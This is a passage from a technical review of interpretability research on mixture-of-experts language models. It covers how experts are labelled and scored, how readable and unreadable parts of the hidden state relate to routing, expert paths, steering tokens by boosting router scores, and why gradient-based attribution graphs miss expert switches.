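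For each of these features, a language model receives passages where the feature is active, some in which the expert runs and some in which it doesn't. It then combines the patterns into one description. For a randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the description lists injury words such as "bruised", code and other formal notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as "diode".

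A second language model tried to predict from each description whether the expert ran in 100 new passages. RouterInterp was the most accurate method in every layer tested:

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Labels from the expert's strongest outputs, as in Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |

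The improvement seems to come from the features. When the language model worked from ordinary passages where the expert ran, without grouping by feature, its descriptions of gpt-oss-20b's experts scored only 0.42. They were too broad, with a recall of 0.81 but a precision of 0.30. Even the RouterInterp descriptions are wrong too often to serve as a full account of an expert.

### Why 0.8 and 0.31 are not comparable

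The same labelling method scored above 0.8 for most experts in Herbst and colleagues' paper but averaged 0.31 on OLMoE-1B-7B in Lasy and colleagues' paper. Much of this difference comes from the mix of test passages. Herbst and colleagues used 10 positive and 10 negative passages per expert, so a scorer that always answers "active" would get 2(0.5)/1.5 = 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative passages, to match how often an expert runs, and the same scorer would get 2(0.15)/1.15 = 0.26.

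Suppose a label leads the scorer to accept 80% of the positive passages and 20% of the negative ones. In the balanced test, it accepts 8 positives and 2 negatives, for an F1 score of 0.8. In the other test, it accepts 12 positives and 17 negatives, so its precision drops to 0.41 and its F1 score to 0.55, although the label is just as good.

The remaining drop from 0.55 to 0.31 must have other causes. One is that Herbst and colleagues took their positive passages from the expert's 40 strongest, out of about 62,500, while Lasy and colleagues used any passage with a token that went to the expert. Lasy and colleagues also told the scorer to reject superficial matches. Under these conditions, 19% of the labels for OLMoE experts were so narrow that they scored zero.

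### How far both accounts can be right

The two papers describe different things. A label based on an expert's strongest outputs can be accurate even if the expert also receives many tokens to which it contributes little. The LaTeX expert, for example, receives varied inputs but has a narrow effect. Lasy and colleagues might find many clusters if they sorted its input features by meaning, even though it does one recognizable job.

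It is harder to think of a single job that would cover "bruised", "diode" and the ends of brand names. But RouterInterp doesn't examine what an expert does with its tokens, and Lasy and colleagues leave open whether the router groups tokens that need similar processing.

A useful next step would be to measure the share of an expert's total contribution, over ordinary text, that comes from tokens its label covers, which neither paper reports. The label "closes brackets in LaTeX" would summarize expert 17 well if bracket-closing tokens supplied 90% of its total, but would describe only its most conspicuous behaviour if they supplied 10%. Until then, the evidence supports the claim that many experts have a strongest effect that can be described, but not the claim that a short label explains when they run. Sequences of experts may be a better unit than single experts for explaining when experts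 run.

### Models built for legible experts

Some researchers change the architecture to make experts easier to describe, which usually reduces performance somewhat. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) give each layer 262,144 tiny experts, built by combining 512 components of one kind with 512 of another. Their best 4.1-billion-parameter model averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for a slightly smaller dense model trained on the same amount of text. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) redesigns the router to select experts partly for how interpretable their activations are, instead of for performance alone. Mankash and colleagues let each expert write to only one coordinate of the layer's output, which raised specificity to 0.52, from 0.27 in their standard mixture-of-experts model. The loss on new text rose from 2.22 to 2.42, so the model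 gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on average. Size may explain part of that gap, since the standard model had a third more parameters. The new design still predicted text slightly better than a dense model with the same computation per token, but it needed 2.6 times as many parameters.

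## Following tokens across layers: expert paths, interventions and circuits

An expert that receives injury words, code and brand names is hard to describe, but the sequence of experts a token visits from layer to layer, called its expert path, may be easier. Suppose one expert receives injury words and code, and an expert in the next layer receives code and the names of herbs. Only code goes to both. Ye and colleagues argue that mixture-of-experts models generally work this way, with polysemantic experts but monosemantic expert paths.

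### The part of the hidden state a router can read

Their argument starts from the router's scores, r = Wh. The router can respond to the hidden state only along the directions in the rows of W, so Ye and colleagues split the hidden state into two perpendicular parts:

h = h_read + h_unread, where W h_unread = 0

The readable part, h_read, is the projection of h onto the row space of W. It alone determines the scores, but the selected experts process both parts.

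Suppose a three-dimensional model has two experts, and the rows of W are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). A token with h = (2, 1, 5) gets scores of 2 and 3. Both rows have a zero in the third position, so the readable part of h is (2, 1, 0) and the unreadable part is (0, 0, 5). Changing the 5 to −100 would leave both scores the same but could greatly change the selected expert's output.

The readable part has at most as many dimensions as the layer has experts. In gpt-oss-20b, that is at most 32 of 2,880 dimensions. Some of the readable part doesn't affect selection either. In the example, the first coordinate adds the same amount to both scores, so only the second determines which expert is selected. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) removes this common component by centering the router's rows before analysing them.

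### What each part predicts

Ye and colleagues ran about 2 million tokens through six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters. They then trained probes to predict each token's highest-scoring expert from one part of its hidden state.

| Probe input | Expert in the current layer | Expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Readable part | about 99% | about 35% |
| Unreadable part | about 67% | about 65–75% |

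They conclude that what drives routing in one layer is nearly irrelevant in the next, and that each layer's experts use the unreadable part to prepare the next routing decision.

The 99% mainly confirms the algebra, since the scores are computed from the readable part. The 67% shows why probe results need caution, because the unreadable part predicts a choice it can't influence. And 35% is too high to call irrelevant, since guessing among 32 to 128 equally used experts would be right only 1% to 3% of the time. The probe on the unreadable part also has the advantage of many more dimensions, 2,848 compared with 32 for the readable part in gpt-oss-20b.

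Ye and colleagues also found that the unreadable part points in much the same direction from one layer to the next, with a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.90, while the readable part changes much more. They take this to mean that the model keeps rewriting the routing signal. However, the same result could appear even if the hidden state didn't change. Suppose h = (1, 1, 4) in two successive layers, and the first router reads only the first coordinate while the second reads only the second. The readable parts are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0. The unreadable parts are (0, 1, 4) and (1, 0, 4), with a similarity of 0.94. A fairer comparison would first align the layers' readable spaces. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics* does this, then uses a single linear map for all layers to predict each routing state from an earlier one.

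They also found that, especially in the middle layers, information about language, token identity and position in the text was mostly in the unreadable part, which the router ignores. This would explain why researchers have found only weak links between routing and these properties in some models. It fits less well with the experts in layer 7 of OLMoE-1B-7B that receive nearly every "Jesus" or every "Tuesday", although a router that groups words by meaning could also produce this pattern.

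### Tokens that share a path

Ye and colleagues plotted the paths of 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using only the highest-scoring expert in each layer. Colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce a list and colons in clock times followed visibly different paths. The token is the same each time, so token-level specialization can't explain the difference.

They then ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens whose highest-scoring experts matched in every layer from 8 to 16. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese for blood lipids and the Spanish "grasa" (fat). A third contained brand names, including Adidas, McDonald and the Chinese name of Lenovo.

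Nine layers of 32 experts allow 32⁹, or about 3.5 × 10¹³, different paths, which is 3.5 million for every token in the sample. If the 10 million tokens took paths at random, we would expect only one or two pairs to match, so the groups reflect real structure. But similar hidden states get similar experts, so tokens that match in nine successive layers will have very similar hidden states and usually related meanings. Small, coherent groups are therefore partly what we should expect from any division this fine.

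The number of tokens that belong to any group also matters, but Ye and colleagues don't report it. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) counted paths through all 24 layers of a smaller model with 16 experts per layer. Their 7.18 million tokens took 6.26 million different paths. Since a shared path has at least two tokens, at least 5.3 million tokens, or 74%, must have had a path to themselves. Tokens would share nine-layer paths more often, but a description of the shared paths could still leave out much of the text.

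Because 7 million tokens can occupy at most 7 million of the 10²⁹ possible paths, the concentration of tokens in a small fraction of paths that Gu and colleagues describe is unavoidable. Their finding that the most frequent paths had recognizable functions is more informative. These functions included punctuation, people's names, and verbs of speech like "said" and "explained".

They also tested how many paths a model needs, using a variant in which neighbouring layers share a router. After 1.25% of training, they identified the most frequent paths and allowed only those for the rest of training. With 500 paths, the model averaged 48.9% on eight benchmarks, about the same as without the restriction (48.7%). Even with 10 paths, it averaged 46.2%. A model apparently doesn't need most fine distinctions between paths, at least if it can adapt during training.

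### What the readable part adds

A better test of the claim compares the readable part with other ways of dividing tokens equally finely. Ye and colleagues sorted the tokens at each layer into 32 clusters, once using the readable part, once using the unreadable part and once using the full hidden state. They then grouped tokens that shared a cluster in every layer from 8 to 16, sampled 100 groups of each kind and had an automated judge screen them for interpretability.

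At least 95% of the groups passed in all three cases, so coherence doesn't distinguish the readable part from the rest of the hidden state. But ten tokens from a readable-part group included 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for the unreadable part and 1.4 for the full state. The unreadable groups were coherent because they mostly repeated one token, while the readable groups contained different tokens with a similar function.

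This is the strongest evidence in the paper, but it supports a narrower claim than the title makes. Routers seem to read directions in which a token's function matters more than its spelling. A control with 32 random directions would show whether this depends on the specific directions the router reads or only on discarding most of the hidden state. The result also doesn't show that a path is a better unit than a cluster of full hidden states, which was just as likely to pass the screen.

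### Forcing tokens onto a path

If paths carry meaning, moving a token to a different path should change what the model does. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B. To build a path for religion, for example, they ran words such as "prayer" and "scripture" through the model and took the most common highest-scoring expert in each layer. While the model generated text, they added a constant to that expert's router score:

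r̃ⱼ = rⱼ + 8, where j is the target expert

The router still chose the other seven experts. As a control, they gave the same boost to a random expert in each layer.

The clearest effect was on the colon. When Athmaram and colleagues moved a type-annotation colon onto the clock-time path, the share of digits in the generated text rose from 0.09 to 0.79, compared with 0.02 on a random path. They describe this as a 44-fold increase over random, but the random path suppressed digits, and the increase over the unmodified model was about ninefold. The model also wrote strings such as "188108824081" more readily than valid times, so the path seems to promote digits in general.

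For religion, they built the path from Chinese words and measured its effect on English ones, so the effect can't be simple repetition of the words used to build the path. On 60 neutral prompts such as "Let me tell you about", English religious words became 7 times as likely as under a random path, and words on a separate list became 12 times as likely. Money words became 3.6 times as likely, but a separate list of money words showed no effect.

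Steering toward a concept barely changed the generated text. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that this is because concept words don't reinforce themselves as digits do, with each digit making another more likely. Consistent with this, steering only the first four tokens was enough to raise the share of digits to 0.60. But much of the difference has a simpler explanation. The combined probability of the religious words rose only from 0.1% to 0.8%, at which rate a model would write one about every 120 tokens, while the probability of clock-time tokens exceeded 40%.

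Of the nine concepts tested, religion and money responded strongly, law responded weakly, and medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time showed no reliable effect. The path for nature even made nature words less likely and religious words more likely. Neither the rarity of a concept's words nor the distinctiveness of their vectors explained which concepts responded.

### How natural the intervention is

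The intervention affects both which expert runs and how much weight it gets. Adding 8 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 3,000. This raised the target expert's routing weight to about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for the top-ranked expert without steering, so the layer's output came almost entirely from the target. With a boost of 6, the target already ranked first in every steered layer, but raising the boost to 8 still increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.14 to 0.46.

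Athmaram and colleagues therefore repeated the religion experiment with smaller weights. At a nominal weight of 0.42, religious words were still 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model, but the result on the separate word list was too uncertain to show an effect. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Randomly chosen experts, including ones matched for how often they run or how large their outputs are, did not reproduce the full effect. This suggests that the choice of expert matters, but the main reported effects depend on weights the model rarely uses.

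Results on other models were mixed:

| Model | Concepts with their own path (of six) | Religious words, relative to a random path |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 | 7.1 times |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 3.2 times |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6 | 1.3 times |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5 | 0.2 times |

Athmaram and colleagues report no steering effect on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They suggest that its shared experts and finely divided routing leave no single expert with enough influence. They also propose that steering works better when concepts have distinct paths, but the table doesn't support this, since OLMoE-1B-7B has six distinct paths and almost no effect.

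Part of OLMoE's problem was that the boost raised the total weight of its selected experts from the usual level of about 0.4 to 0.98. When the researchers kept the total at its usual level, steering a colon token raised the share of digits from 0.04 to 0.28, though only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time.

These experiments show that a path can steer the output, but not that the model needs the path in normal use. When Athmaram and colleagues removed one expert that the model had selected on its own, they found no reliable drop specific to the concept. Other experts may have compensated, and nobody has yet tested removing a whole path.

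Removing single experts had clearer effects in a model built for the purpose. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained a model of about 80 million parameters with 1,024 tiny experts per layer, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Blocking one expert associated with time words lowered their probability by 34%, and blocking a geographic expert lowered the probability of place names by 23%. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because at most 12 experts run at a time, so a random one would rarely have been running.

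### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Paths show which experts run, but explaining a particular answer also requires knowing what those experts compute and how later layers use it. In dense models, researchers often study this with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing its own input, it predicts a feed-forward network's output from that network's input (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). Researchers can then analyze the transcoder's few active features in place of the network's many neurons.

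An attribution graph uses these features to trace one prediction. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens, and each connection is weighted by how much one node contributes to the other. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes the usual approach, which holds attention fixed and treats the remaining computation as linear, so that contributions add up along each route. *ADAG* (2026) builds its graphs from neurons instead, keeping only those whose share of the output, as calculated from gradients, is large enough.

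In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) asked the dense model Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, the graph contained one neuron that responds to "red" and "transparent", another for colours in general, and a third for words that sound like "red", such as "ted". A transcoder combined these neurons into features whose strongest activations were all on "red".

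### Why gradients miss expert switches

Expert layers make such graphs harder to build. The weights that process a token depend on which experts the router selects, so two features may be connected on one token but not on the next. Expert selection also changes abruptly, and a gradient can miss the effect of switching experts because it measures only the effect of very small changes.

The four-expert layer from the beginning shows the problem. Experts 1 and 3 ran, with scores of 2.0 and 1.0, and expert 2 didn't, with a score of 0.5. Raising expert 2's score to 0.9 changes nothing, so the gradient with respect to that score is zero. Raising it to 1.1 makes expert 2 replace expert 3. If expert 2 outputs (−4, 0), the layer's weighted sum jumps from (1.46, 1.61) to (0.27, 0), which you couldn't have predicted from any gradient taken before the switch.

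*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured the consequences for Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients as the input changes gradually from a blank baseline to the real prompt. In a smooth model, the contributions of all the input tokens should add up to the total change in the output. In OLMoE-1B-7B, the median gap between the two was 56% of the total change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen used the experts selected for the real prompt at every step, the gap fell steadily to 17% at 200 steps. The rankings were still useful without this fix, since deleting tokens in order of their attribution beat a random order for 91% of the predictions tested.

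Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, studied the effect of replacing experts. They swapped selected experts for unselected ones in up to three layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, and tried to predict how the gap between the scores of two answers would change. If f(t) is this gap as the swap goes gradually from t = 0 to t = 1, the total effect is

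f(1) − f(0) = ∫ f′(t) dt + the sum of the jumps

The jumps occur where later layers switch experts. More gradient samples improve the estimate of the integral but don't account for the jumps. Xu and colleagues found that going from 5 to 20 samples reduced the error on Qwen only from 0.05692 to 0.05691.

They then ran the real models with all later expert choices held fixed. The gradient method's error fell from 0.055 to 0.0002 on Qwen and from 0.122 to 0.001 on Gemma, while the swaps kept over 90% of their average effect. This is strong evidence that expert switches cause most of the error.

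To estimate the missing effect, Xu and colleagues recorded what the unselected experts would have output and predicted which of them later routers would choose. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, this cut the error by 60% on Qwen and 47% on Gemma. But their method takes more computation than making the swaps and running the model, so it is mainly useful so far for explaining why gradients fail.

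### First attempts on expert layers

Shabalin and Piotrowski describe in an appendix what appears to be the only published transcoder trained on an expert layer. The layer, in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 131,584 neurons. A typical transcoder for a model of this size has 262,144 features, roughly enough for two per neuron, one for positive and one for negative activations. The transcoder's features matched only 26% of the neurons, or 44% when training started from the neurons' own directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend at least four times as many features as neurons, which for expert layers "practically means not using transcoders at all".

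The alternative is to build graphs from the neurons inside experts. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for two Qwen models and inspected a handful of graphs by hand. In many layers, one expert dominated, and its neurons seemed to share a theme. They did not measure the shared theme, but they measured how concentrated the influence was in Gemma 4 26B-A4B on 23 short prompts. The layers averaged 0.92 on the Gini index, which is 0 when all experts have equal influence and approaches 1 when one has nearly all of it. An even split among each token's selected experts would have given 0.62.

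If this holds up, a researcher could simplify circuit analysis by concentrating on one or two routed experts per layer. But in most layers the shared expert had more influence than all the routed experts combined, and its neurons were largely polysemantic. In the last five layers, no neurons from routed experts remained after the researchers removed the less influential nodes. They suggest that routed experts may matter little there, or that the graphs may measure their influence badly. The second explanation is plausible, because gradient-based graphs leave out any influence a neuron has by changing which experts run later.
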